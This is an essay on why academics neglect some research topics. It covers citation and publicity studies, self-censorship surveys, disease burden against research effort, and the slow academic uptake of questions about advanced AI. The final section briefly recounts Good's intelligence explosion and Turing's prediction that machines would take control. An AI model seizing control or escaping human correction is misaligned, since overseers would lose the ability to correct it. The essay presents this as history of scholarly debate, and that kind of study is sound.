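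Evidence from physics suggests that much of the citation advantage of publicised papers comes from selection. Antonoyiannakis (2021), in *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?*, studied papers from *Physical Review Letters* that had been highlighted on eight platforms. A commentary in the online magazine *Physics* predicted later citations better than any other highlight, including one in *Nature*, which has far more readers. The citation advantage was larger for papers that editors and referees had vetted more thoroughly. Publicity probably does help, but a researcher would be unwise to count on a gain close to 73 percent.

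### Subjects already in the news

Most papers never get the chance to attract public interest. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research* found that 15 US news outlets ignored 68 percent of 1,155 archaeology papers. They covered 41 of the 42 papers in *Nature*, but only 18 percent of those in the specialist journal *Antiquity*. Universities also choose which papers to publicise. AlphaGalileo's *From the lab to the headlines* reports that at a neuroscience institute in Barcelona, only papers with a press release received any news coverage. A press officer who decides that a paper won't interest anyone may therefore never find out whether she was right.

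Journalists also return to subjects their readers already care about. *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* found that, among studies that followed up an earlier finding, newspapers covered 9.7 percent of those about lifestyle but only 1.2 percent of the rest.

Journals seem to follow the subjects covered in the news to some extent. In *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl (2023) took 983 papers that had received heavy international news coverage and counted similar papers in a biomedical database during the two years before and the two years after, adjusting for the database's growth. In 59 percent of cases, journals published more on the topic afterwards. If coverage made no difference and topics were as likely to grow as to shrink, the figure would be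 about 50 percent.

The effect is modest, and coverage may not have caused it, since a disease outbreak, for example, interests journalists and scientists at the same time. The measure is also rough. When Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues checked the "similar" papers for two of the topics, only about half were on the same subject.

Public funders have a more direct reason to favour familiar subjects, because they depend on politicians who must justify the spending to voters. A grant for childhood cancer research needs little explanation. In July 2003, the US congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, arguing that work on "devastating diseases" deserved the money much more. His proposal failed by two votes.

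### The wrong list

That October, a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants were for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and no researcher lost funding.

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) surveyed the researchers who had come under attack, and 82 of the 162 replied. About half said they now kept risky words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" out of the titles and summaries of their NIH applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".

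Seventeen percent of the researchers had dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and another 7 percent had redesigned theirs to be less sensitive. One researcher stopped studying single people from sexual minorities and studied married heterosexual couples instead. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left academic research. About a tenth said the controversy had made them more determined to finish and publicise their work.

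This is unusually direct evidence about topic choice, although it relies on what people remembered two or three years later. Kempner says the survey can't prove that the controversy caused the changes. People with strong feelings may also have been more likely to reply, or may have been too nervous to reply. Seventeen percent of the 82 respondents is 14 people, so even if nobody who ignored the survey had dropped anything, about 9 percent of all the researchers under attack would have done so. The survey left out junior researchers who only watched the controversy, and they may have had more to fear.

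The disguised applications also make neglect harder to measure. If researchers stop using the word "homosexual" but continue the same studies, a keyword search will show a false decline. Kempner could not use such a search to check whether funding for sexuality research had fallen.

### Cautionary tales

Researchers also learn which topics to avoid from what has happened to other researchers. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) reports on interviews with 41 academics at leading US departments, mostly in fields that attract controversy, such as microbiology, sociology and the study of drugs and alcohol. Many brought up famous scandals, including Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which volunteers believed they were giving other people electric shocks. Stories known only within one department or field could be just as powerful. One researcher described a colleague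 who had studied whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, and who left the field after a state agency withdrew his funding.

Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005) had already reported on the same interviews in *Science*. Nearly half of the researchers felt constrained by formal rules, such as government regulations, but they felt more affected by informal pressure from activists, journalists, politicians and colleagues. Forty-two percent said their own work had been targeted for censure. Several studied mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal rights groups. This choice changed their methods but not necessarily their research question.

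These percentages don't apply to academics in general, because Kempner and colleagues chose researchers from fields they expected to be sensitive. The interviews may also miss many decisions to avoid a topic, since few researchers in the pilot interviews could easily recall a line of work they had decided against. Someone who learns as a student that a subject causes trouble may never consider it seriously enough to remember rejecting it.

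### What psychologists keep to themselves

Other academics, not only politicians, can make a subject uncomfortable. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues invited 4,603 psychologists to take an anonymous survey in late 2021, and 470 answered at least some of it. The survey listed ten controversial conclusions, for example that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution, or that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. For each one, the professors rated how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely).

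Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50, depending on the conclusion. It was about the same for tenured professors (40) as for the rest (41). When asked what they risked by speaking openly, professors rated attacks on social media at 64 on average, being shunned by some of their peers at 55 and being fired at only 18. Tenure protects only against being fired. The academics in the study by Tripodi and colleagues who took up new topics after tenure may therefore have moved to subjects that were unfamiliar but not embarrassing.

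Most of the psychologists had little wish to punish a hypothetical scholar who used genes or evolution to explain differences between races or sexes in domains where women or Black people do worse on average. On the same scale, their support averaged 15 for shunning the scholar and 6 for firing them. Clark and colleagues suggest that a vocal minority may be intimidating a silent majority.

Opposition from a small minority of academics may be enough to make a topic hard to publicise. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which between 9 and 25 percent of academics supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. If 9 percent of academics support such campaigns and their views are independent, a department of 20 has an 85 percent chance of including at least one supporter. A single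 hostile colleague usually can't get a scholar fired, but can make it much harder for them to get tenure.

However, Clark and colleagues asked professors about speaking, not about choosing topics. A professor might gladly collect data on a question that she would rather not discuss at a conference. Only about 10 percent of professors responded, so the most frightened may also be missing. For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant to share their views. These conclusions may therefore be more popular among psychologists than their public statements suggest, but we can't tell from the survey how many studies have never been carried out.

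### Flying saucers

Some subjects are embarrassing even though nobody thinks the results would hurt anyone. Three researchers sent a survey about unidentified anomalous phenomena, the US government's current term for UFOs, to nearly 40,000 academics in 14 disciplines. Only 1,549 (about 4 percent) replied, according to the University of Virginia's *UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They’ve Had Strange Sightings* (2023). One recipient wrote back, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck."

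About 19 percent said that they or someone close to them had seen something that might qualify, so the share who had seen anything themselves could be much smaller. The researchers who ran the survey told Inverse that curiosity outweighed scepticism or indifference. That may be true only of people curious enough to open the email, which many of their colleagues apparently took for spam. Expressing curiosity in an anonymous survey is also very different from putting one's name to a research proposal. One respondent who had reported two sightings had stopped telling people about them because they thought he or she was crazy or lying.

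Academics might avoid studying UFOs even if the subject weren't embarrassing. A NASA panel named two main obstacles to research, negative opinions about studying them and a lack of good data. Sightings are usually brief and often happen at night in remote places, so even a physicist who didn't fear ridicule might have nothing to measure. The survey can't show which obstacle matters more.

Ridicule may also protect science from error. Kempner and colleagues mention that researchers interested in extrasensory perception hear horror stories about ruined careers. If a field has produced nothing reliable for decades, these stories may keep young researchers from wasting their careers on it. But people who ridicule a subject don't distinguish well between careful and careless work. A careful scientist with a good reputation has more to lose than a crank, so ridicule may leave the subject to cranks,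 whose work then seems to justify the ridicule. A subject's reputation for speculation can have a similar effect, as it did for many years with questions about advanced AI.

### When researchers find nothing

Null results, where researchers look for an effect and find no good evidence of it, are hard to publicise. In *Media Stars*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2025) examined the statistical tests in three leading health journals from 2016 to 2022. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if it would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect. Findings that just met this threshold received 60 to 110 percent more attention outside academia than findings that just missed it, although the evidence for the two is almost equally strong.

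These findings had already appeared in good journals, so referees and editors can't be entirely to blame for the gap. Journalists and other readers may prefer a clear positive answer, and authors may give more space to their significant results. Follow-up studies also get less publicity, whatever they find. Newspapers covered 13.1 percent of the first studies to report a biomedical association but 2.4 percent of later studies. A researcher who shows that a famous finding was wrong can't expect as much publicity as the person who announced it.

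For Ines, this is another reason to stay with the measured rivers. She might spend two years on the unmeasured ones and discover that no available method forecasts their floods better than guesswork. This result would save other hydrologists a lot of time, but she would struggle to interest a journal in it, let alone a newspaper.

Unpublished null results can also make a topic look neglected when it isn't. Suppose 20 teams separately test a treatment that doesn't work, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. There is a 64 percent chance that at least one team will seem to find an effect. If teams publish only positive results, a newcomer will probably see one or two encouraging papers on a subject that hardly anyone seems to have studied, and may waste a year testing the treatment again.

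### Findings too dangerous to publish

Researchers sometimes have good reason to keep a striking result from the public. In 2002, *Science* caused an outcry by publishing a paper that described how to synthesise the polio virus. The following year, a group of leading journals issued a statement accepting that editors may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good. *Scientometric analyses of studies on the role of innate variation* gives the example of a later dispute over research on how to alter the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Employers also withhold results for commercial reasons, and some AI companies review their researchers' papers before release.

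The argument for withholding findings is that nobody can undo publication. Schatz reports in *Science publishing versus security* that John Marburger, then director of the White House science office, warned that governments can outlaw biological weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. But people working on vaccines may need the same information, and no editor can be sure in advance who will use it or how.

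Scientists sometimes avoid dangerous work before there is anything to publish. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had considered the risks. Kempner and colleagues point out that such a pause also reassures the public and helps scientists avoid outside regulation. A researcher quoted in their 2005 article said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen". If everyone follows that rule, the lack of papers on making pathogens more virulent is a success.

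Researchers seem to distinguish this kind of restraint from taboo. Of the 41 academics interviewed, 36 agreed that a journal should reject a paper whose data came from unethical methods, but 37 disagreed that it should reject one because its results clashed with social norms. About three-quarters of the psychologists surveyed by Clark and colleagues said either that nobody should ever suppress social science findings, or that there should first be evidence that suppression is the only way to avoid harm.

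## When is a topic neglected for good reason?

Danger is one good reason to leave a topic alone, but a much more common one is that nobody knows how to make progress on it. An intractable topic isn't neglected in the strict sense, however important it is. Defenders of academics' choices think intractability explains many of the gaps that critics blame on incentives.

### Problems without an attack

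In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", the mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs, where he had worked, had tried to invent time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel prize and any amount of money. "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack," he said, meaning a plausible way to begin. Suppose an antigravity machine would be worth a million times as much as an ordinary physics paper, but a physicist who spent her career on it would have one chance in a billion of building one. On average, her career's work would be worth a thousandth of an ordinary paper.

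The biologist Peter Medawar gave a similar answer to the writer Arthur Koestler, whose book *The Act of Creation* he reviewed in 1964. According to LibraryThing's page on Medawar's essay collection *The Art of the Soluble*, Koestler had complained that scientists don't seem to tackle the big, hard questions, and Medawar replied that "no scientist is admired for failing". Today in Science History quotes the review's best-known line, in which Medawar says that if politics is the art of the possible, "research is surely the art ...".

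Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, thought that whole fields choose problems they expect to be able to solve. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he describes ordinary research as solving puzzles within a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and past successes that a field takes for granted. A puzzle is supposed to test skill, so it has to have a solution. Failing to fit together pieces taken at random from two jigsaw boxes doesn't show that you are bad at jigsaws. Kuhn suspected that curing cancer and designing a lasting peace might also have no solution. "Intrinsic value is no criterion for a puzzle," he writes. He thinks science seems to progress so fast partly because scientists stick to problems that a clever enough person ought to be able to solve. He accepts that a paradigm can "insulate the community from those socially important problems" that don't fit its tools,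 but adds that such problems can be a distraction.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi went further and defended the judgement of the profession as a whole. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he says that scientists look for work that has "a sufficient degree of plausibility", originality and scientific value. Scientific value depends on the work's accuracy, its importance to the rest of science and the interest of its subject. Great accuracy can make up for a dull subject, as in physics, and an interesting subject can make up for less accuracy, as in biology. Akerlof complains that economists give accuracy too much weight, but Polanyi trusts scientists to get the balance about right. He also thinks that a scientist should choose a problem "neither too hard nor too easy for him", since either kind would waste his abilities.

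Polanyi thinks physicists showed good judgement when they ignored a colleague's result. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms giving a metal wire far more energy than anyone thought possible. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no mistake, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiments worth repeating, and they seem to have missed nothing. Polanyi admits that dismissing implausible results sometimes suppresses excellent unorthodox work, but he writes that "these risks have to be taken" because otherwise cranks would swamp the journals.

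Polanyi had also seen an official search for neglected topics fail. In 1945 a committee that advised on university funding asked the Royal Society to list subjects that deserved more attention. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. One of its recommendations was a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody ever mentioned this to him at Manchester, where he was a professor of chemistry. He concluded that universities should appoint the ablest people, whatever they work on. However, he had thought the exercise pointless from the start, and a committee of professors may not be the best group to identify topics that their own profession overlooks.

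### Who looks for a way in?

Researchers often have to find or build a way to study a topic, though all four men treat tractability mainly as a fact to accept. Some genes are easier to study than others partly because earlier biologists made tools for them. Hamming recognised this in the same talk, when he said that great scientists keep in mind ten or twenty important problems for which they are looking for an attack. He also complained that most scientists spend their time on problems they don't believe are important.

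A problem can also look hopeless for decades and then be solved. Eighteenth-century scientists repeatedly failed to derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some of them proposed changing the law of gravity. In 1750, as Kuhn recounts, one of them worked out how to apply the existing laws successfully. Scientists had kept trying because Newton's theory had already solved so many other problems. Researchers in a new area have no theory with such a record, so they may give up sooner on a question that is no harder.

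Medawar's reply to Koestler is also about incentives, because more people would look for ways into difficult topics if colleagues admired careful failures. Gross and Bergstrom's model explains why colleagues might not, since failure looks so much like idleness. If Ines worked out how to test forecasts for the unmeasured rivers, later hydrologists would benefit, but she might get only one paper out of it.

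Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, develops this argument in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, beginning with financial markets. If a share is obviously too cheap, somebody will buy it for a profit, which raises the price, so obvious bargains don't last. This works only because the person who notices the mistake gains by correcting it. Houses in a city can stay overpriced for years because people who notice have no easy way to bet against them. Similarly, a gap in research that everyone can see will persist if nobody able to fill it would gain by doing so.

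Yudkowsky gives three main reasons why this happens. The people who make a decision may not benefit from it. Those who know about a problem may be unable to convince anyone else, because hundreds of other people are also demanding attention. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can leave on their own. For example, a researcher who uses better but unfamiliar statistics may be unable to publish in the journals that departments look at when they hire. A department that ignored those journals would need another way to judge candidates, and its standing might suffer.

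Yudkowsky's main example concerns babies who cannot digest food and need nutrition through a vein. For decades, American hospitals used soybean oil as the fat in this nutrition, and many of the babies developed severe liver damage. In a small comparison of babies whose livers were already damaged, 18 of the 49 given soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of the 42 given fish oil. Yudkowsky argues that even if doctors all agreed that somebody should run a large trial to settle the matter, those who ran and paid for it would have little to gain, because journals and history books give most of the credit to whoever first suggests an effect.

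This example supports a narrower claim than the neglect of whole topics, because doctors at Boston Children's Hospital had already studied the question and published their results. Much of the delay came from drug regulation, and American regulators approved the fish oil in 2018, the year after the book appeared. Academic credit may partly explain why confirmation was slow, but it can't fully explain it.

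The argument is also too easy to use. Anyone whose favourite idea academics ignore can say that nobody had an incentive to take it up, whether or not the idea is good. The argument shows only that a topic can be neglected for a long time without being hopeless. To find out whether incentives explain a particular case of neglect, one can compare the attention the topic gets with an independent measure of its importance, see whether researchers change topics when the rewards change, and check whether outsiders have made progress that insiders could have made.

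### Papers and disease

Medicine is a good field in which to compare attention with importance, because the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates how much harm each disease does. It measures that harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, grouped 134 diseases by where they do most harm per person, and counted papers on them from 2010 to 2014. Diseases that weigh more heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, caused 13 percent of the global burden and received 34 percent of the papers, or 2.6 times their share. Diseases almost confined to poorer countries, such as malaria, caused 14 percent of the burden and received 4 percent of the papers, or 0.3 times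 their share. For each year of healthy life lost, the rich countries' diseases therefore received about nine times as many papers. (Yegros-Yegros and colleagues put the figure at ten.)

Much of this gap comes from where the researchers are. Rich countries bear about 10 percent of the disease burden but publish nearly 80 percent of the papers. The poorest countries devote almost 70 percent of their papers to diseases that mainly affect poorer countries, which roughly matches their own needs, but they publish only 0.6 percent of the world's papers. Only 3 percent of rich countries' papers are on the diseases almost confined to poorer countries, but those papers make up 58 percent of all research on these diseases.

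In an earlier study, *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014) compared the effects of need and money more directly. They estimated the market for treating each of 111 conditions by multiplying the healthy years lost to it in each country by that country's average income, then adding up the results. By this measure, one year lost in a country with an average income of $50,000 counts as much as 25 years lost in one with an average income of $2,000.

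Global burden explained none of the differences in how many articles the conditions received. An extra $10 billion in market size was associated with 3.6 percent more articles the following year and 5.2 percent more clinical trials. For articles in general, the estimated range for an extra 10 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) was from 11 percent fewer to 1 percent more, which is consistent with no relationship, although Evans and colleagues describe the relationship with burden as significantly negative.

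Within countries, however, an extra 10 million DALYs lost to a condition went with 74 percent more articles by that country's researchers and more than four times as many trials, although the trial figure is very uncertain. Evans and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly respond to the needs of their own countries, and that the world's research follows the market because rich countries do most of it. On this account, a cancer researcher in Chicago is working on something her country needs, and better academic incentives might not change her topic.

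Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also looked for signs that career incentives affect what researchers study. Papers on diseases of poorer countries were slightly more likely than papers on diseases of rich ones to appear in the top quarter of journals. But papers on rich countries' diseases received 18 percent more citations than expected for their field and year, while papers on the diseases almost confined to poorer countries received 16 percent fewer. Among papers written entirely within rich countries, though, those on the diseases almost confined to poorer ones did best, so a German scientist wouldn't necessarily lose citations by studying malaria.

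The incentive looks more harmful in middle-income countries such as China and India. Researchers there who worked without foreign partners tended to receive fewer citations for studying diseases of poorer countries. In richer middle-income countries, including China, diseases of rich countries were the subject of 30 percent of papers but caused only 19 percent of the disease burden. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call the link between these findings very speculative, partly because universities in these countries often reward journal rank rather than citations.

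None of these figures measures tractability, meaning how much of a disease's harm new research could prevent. DALYs measure only the harm itself. For some conditions, such as complications of childbirth, doctors already have solutions that don't reach everyone who needs them. *State of the evidence*, a global survey of clinical trials, lists highly effective existing treatments among the factors that affect which health problems researchers study.

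Suppose people worldwide lose 10 million years of healthy life to disease A, and existing treatments would save 9 million of those years if everyone received them. People lose 4 million years to disease B, which has no treatment. A new treatment could save at most 1 million further years for people with A, but up to 4 million for people with B. Researchers could therefore reasonably publish more on B, even though A does more than twice as much harm.

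But doctors can be wrong about what they think they know. They had long promoted extra fluids as an emergency treatment for children with severe infections, but Evans and colleagues mention a large trial in Africa which found that the fluids increased deaths in the short term. Malaria research can also make progress, as the WHO has recommended two vaccines against the disease since 2021. Differences in tractability could justify part of the ninefold gap, but probably not all of it.

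### Dung beetles and human extinction

For *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom searched for four phrases in Scopus, a large database of academic papers, in August 2012. "Human extinction" returned fewer results than "dung beetle", "Star Trek" or "zinc oxalate". He found it striking that less important topics received so much more academic attention than existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

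The search counted papers that used a particular phrase, though, and much relevant work doesn't use it. A paper on asteroid impacts, nuclear winter or the spread of a new virus could help to prevent human extinction without mentioning it. Bostrom accepts in a note that many academic papers bear on individual existential risks. The search might also have included irrelevant papers, such as one about "pre-human extinction rates" in birds.

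With a better search, we would still have to decide what to compare the number with. Dung beetles are cheap to study and have some practical use. Australia imported them in the 1960s to bury cattle dung and reduce the number of flies. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called a similar complaint by Bostrom amusingly wrong-headed, on the grounds that somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. This misses his point about priorities, but nobody had to choose between funding research on dung beetles and on human survival. Even if we knew there were exactly 1,000 papers on beetles and 100 on extinction, we wouldn't know what one more paper on either would achieve.

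The count does support the more limited conclusion that not many academics have treated human extinction as a subject in its own right, since otherwise the phrase would have turned up more often. Bostrom also calls works on existential risk as such rare. Given how much is at stake, this is a good reason to ask why there is so little of this work, but we can't tell from the count.

Bostrom's answer includes both kinds of explanation. He says the biggest risks are "not amenable to plug-and-play scientific research methodologies", which is close to Akerlof's point about Hardness. He also says that some of the underlying questions in philosophy remain unsolved. Many of the key ideas were also new, so a scholar who wanted to study existential risk in 1990 would have had to invent the concept first.

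### When the rewards change

If rewards keep researchers away from a topic, better rewards should bring them to it. If the obstacle is instead that nobody knows how to approach it, more money may still produce papers but should produce little progress. A test of the two explanations therefore has to consider what researchers discover as well as how many switch to the topic. Tenure provides a mild version of this test, since academics often take up new topics once their jobs are safe, but this is little evidence of whether those topics had been neglected.

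The disease figures show what happens when importance changes but the reward system mostly doesn't. *Global distribution of research efforts* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) matched 8.6 million papers to the burden of the diseases they were about. Between 1999 and 2019, the mismatch between research and burden fell by about half because infectious diseases were doing less harm. Scientists had hardly changed what they studied, and the mismatch would have fallen by almost exactly as much if each disease's share of research had stayed at its 1999 level. The study found no sign that research followed the burden of disease even ten years later.

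Researchers may have stayed with their subjects because they had spent years training in them and because, as Schmallenbach and colleagues note, funders expect documented expertise. A disease can also do less harm because research on it is succeeding, and that is not a reason to stop the research. Still, the share of the world's disease burden due to heart disease and strokes rose by about four percentage points, while their share of research stayed about the same.

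Respiratory infections and tuberculosis made up 8 percent of the disease burden before the pandemic, but only 3 percent of disease research in 2019. With the arrival of COVID-19, which belongs to this category, their share of the burden rose to 16 percent, and their share of research rose to between 12 and 14 percent in 2020 and 2021. The research also achieved a great deal, since the first vaccines were in use by the end of 2020. This is strong evidence that researchers can change topics quickly despite their training and habits.

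It is weaker evidence about academic credit in particular, because the pandemic brought money, publicity and fast publication while also making the topic much more important and supplying millions of patients to study. A cleaner test would change only the rewards. For instance, a funder could choose an unfashionable subject by lottery from a list of equally important ones, offer long grants to study it, and ask independent experts ten years later what the money had achieved.

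A funder of a neglected topic would need to watch which questions researchers took up. Bostrom predicted that extra money for existential risk would go mostly to relatively minor risks that established fields could study with familiar methods. The number of papers would then rise, but there would be little work on the questions academics had avoided.

### Progress by outsiders

People outside academia sometimes work on a topic that academics neglect. If they make progress with tools that academics also had, the topic wasn't as intractable as it looked. If capable outsiders have worked on it for decades and achieved nothing, the academics who stayed away were probably right.

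Yudkowsky describes a small example from his own life in *Inadequate Equilibria*. His partner had winter depression, and the light boxes that doctors recommend hadn't helped. He thought that much more light might, but could find no study of it, so he filled their home with LED bulbs, and it seemed to work. This is weak evidence, because she was only one patient and knew she was getting a new treatment. In 2022 Sandkühler and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 62 patients to a very bright room or a standard light box, and both groups improved by about the same amount. The idea was worth testing, but it wasn't a breakthrough. Bright LED bulbs had also become cheap only a few years before Yudkowsky bought his, so academics hadn't been ignoring this option for long.

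Successful outsiders are also a biased sample, because hardly anyone hears about the ones who fail. If 1,000 outsiders each attempt a problem they have a one in 200 chance of solving, about five will succeed. Academics who avoided those problems because success was unlikely would still have been right about the odds.

An outsider's success does not always mean that insiders were avoiding the topic. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, who is known for his work on ageing, proved that at least five colours are needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians had been trying since 1950 to improve on the previous minimum of four.

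Mathematicians could check de Grey's answer and agree that it was progress. In a field without such checks, insiders may judge an outsider's work by the same standards that led them to avoid the topic, while the outsider may have lower standards. This makes the dispute over decision theory and AI hard to settle, because the two sides disagree about whether the outsiders made any progress.

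## Why did academics leave questions about advanced AI alone for so long?

Most of the early discussion of machines more intelligent than people took place outside universities, but the argument behind it came from an academic, the eminent statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

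Academics had plenty of chances to hear about advanced AI. Good gave talks on it at a conference in Los Angeles in 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in 1963, according to the blog post *Good 1964*. In an essay from the same period, Good (1962) suggested starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton" for slightly more. They could then educate this machine and ask it to design its successor. Turing had made a similar prediction in 1951, that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and few academics made it in the next 45 years.

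### Chalmers and his critics

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to change this with *The Singularity* (2010). He wrote that one might expect philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take great interest in an intelligence explosion, but that they hadn't. Most discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The exceptions included Bostrom, Hanson and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had organised symposia on the subject at Indiana and Stanford. Chalmers suggested that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" might have put academics off.

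Academics had some reason to be put off by earlier predictions. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1996 Yudkowsky had predicted an intelligence explosion by 2021, though he later disowned the estimate. Chalmers made the argument depend less on dates and set it out in steps, so anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. He claimed that human-level AI would arrive within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human within decades of that, and, within further decades, AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed that a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent any of these steps.

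Chalmers had been thinking about the subject since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory. He took it up again after the organisers of a non-academic conference, the Singularity Summit, invited him to speak in 2009. By then he was one of the best-known philosophers of mind and could raise an odd question without much risk to his career. But he doesn't say that fear had held him back, and he had argued for the idea on Australian television in 1996.

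After publishing Chalmers's article, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on it. In a response also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. About four of the articles said that an intelligence explosion was likely, and another eleven or so were sympathetic to the idea. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. These numbers don't measure opinion among academics in general, because people who found the subject silly had little reason to write about it. But once a respected philosopher had raised the question in an academic journal, other academics were willing to discuss it there.

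Only three of the seven wholehearted sceptics engaged with Chalmers's argument in detail. One was the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who objected that each improvement might be smaller than the last. If the first machine gained 10 units of intelligence over humans, the next another 5, the next 2.5 and so on, the total gain would never exceed 20. Chalmers replied that he had defined every step as having at least some fixed size. That answers the formal objection but leaves open whether real machines could keep improving by that much.

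McDermott and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also thought other topics deserved more attention. McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and Dennett named our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that if there was even a 1 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment. He accepted that the hundred might achieve nothing, but argued that nobody could judge whether the topic was tractable until some people had thought about it.

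### Hanson's reply

Hanson, one of the mild sceptics, agreed with most of Chalmers's predictions but thought the analysis added little, because the same predictions follow from ordinary historical trends. Humanity can already do far more than it could 100,000 years ago, and average scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points a decade for a century.

Growth has also accelerated. The number of human foragers doubled roughly every 100,000 years, the number of farmers every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Farming grew about 100 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 67 times as fast as farming. After another jump of that size, the economy would double every two or three months. Hanson thought a new era, if one was coming, should start within a century or so.

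Hanson also thought the conflicts Chalmers feared were familiar, since older generations have always worried that younger ones will take their resources and abandon their values. He proposed enforcing contracts on retirement and inheritance, so that older generations could save for themselves and pay younger ones to keep up particular loyalties. He thought this would be easier than proving that a machine and all its descendants would always have good values.

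Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored how quickly the change might come. If intelligence scores rose by three points a decade, they would rise by 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people cleverer than anyone alive, but the difference would be far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse. Hanson's case therefore depends on another jump in growth, and two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third. Contracts also help only if someone can enforce them against the stronger party.

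If Hanson was right, academics had missed less than Chalmers thought, since economists already studied growth and lawyers already studied inheritance. But even Hanson thought there were new questions, such as whether generations might have fewer conflicts over values if people could copy minds directly instead of raising children.

### A field with a reputation to protect

AI researchers knew more than philosophers about what machines could do, but they had their own reasons to avoid the subject. Vincent Conitzer, then a computer scientist at Duke University, described these reasons in a *Prospect* essay, *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). By his account, the researchers who founded the field in the 1950s promised far more than they could deliver. Their programs worked on toy examples but failed on real problems, and AI lost funding and credibility. After this happened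 a second time, researchers became careful and turned to narrower problems. Many who worked on machine learning no longer wanted to be called AI researchers.

Conitzer saw the results when Bostrom spoke at a large AI conference in Phoenix in 2016. Some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he didn't deserve. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, got a laugh by calling the talk blissfully free of data, though he acknowledged that this was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main association, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. In Akerlof's terms, they were complaining that the topic was soft.

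Apart from concerns about reputation, many AI researchers left these questions alone because they thought that several essential components of advanced AI were still missing. They had once expected to learn a lot about intelligence from a program that could beat the world chess champion, but it turned out to rely on special tricks of little use elsewhere. So when a program learned to play old Atari games surprisingly well, they may have assumed that the hard problems lay somewhere else. Conitzer warned at the time that their forecasts could be badly wrong, since most of them had also dismissed the research that led to deep learning, the method behind the Atari program. Progress since then has been much faster than most of them expected.

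*Prospect*'s title for Conitzer's essay was a question about where the philosophical scrutiny of AI was. Conitzer mainly urged AI researchers to join the debate, which he thought would otherwise go on without them and be less informed. But he also described how little contact AI researchers and philosophers had. On a panel in Phoenix, the physicist Max Tegmark asked whether the panellists would want a virtual assistant to be conscious. Nobody took the question, and nobody mentioned the large philosophical literature on consciousness.

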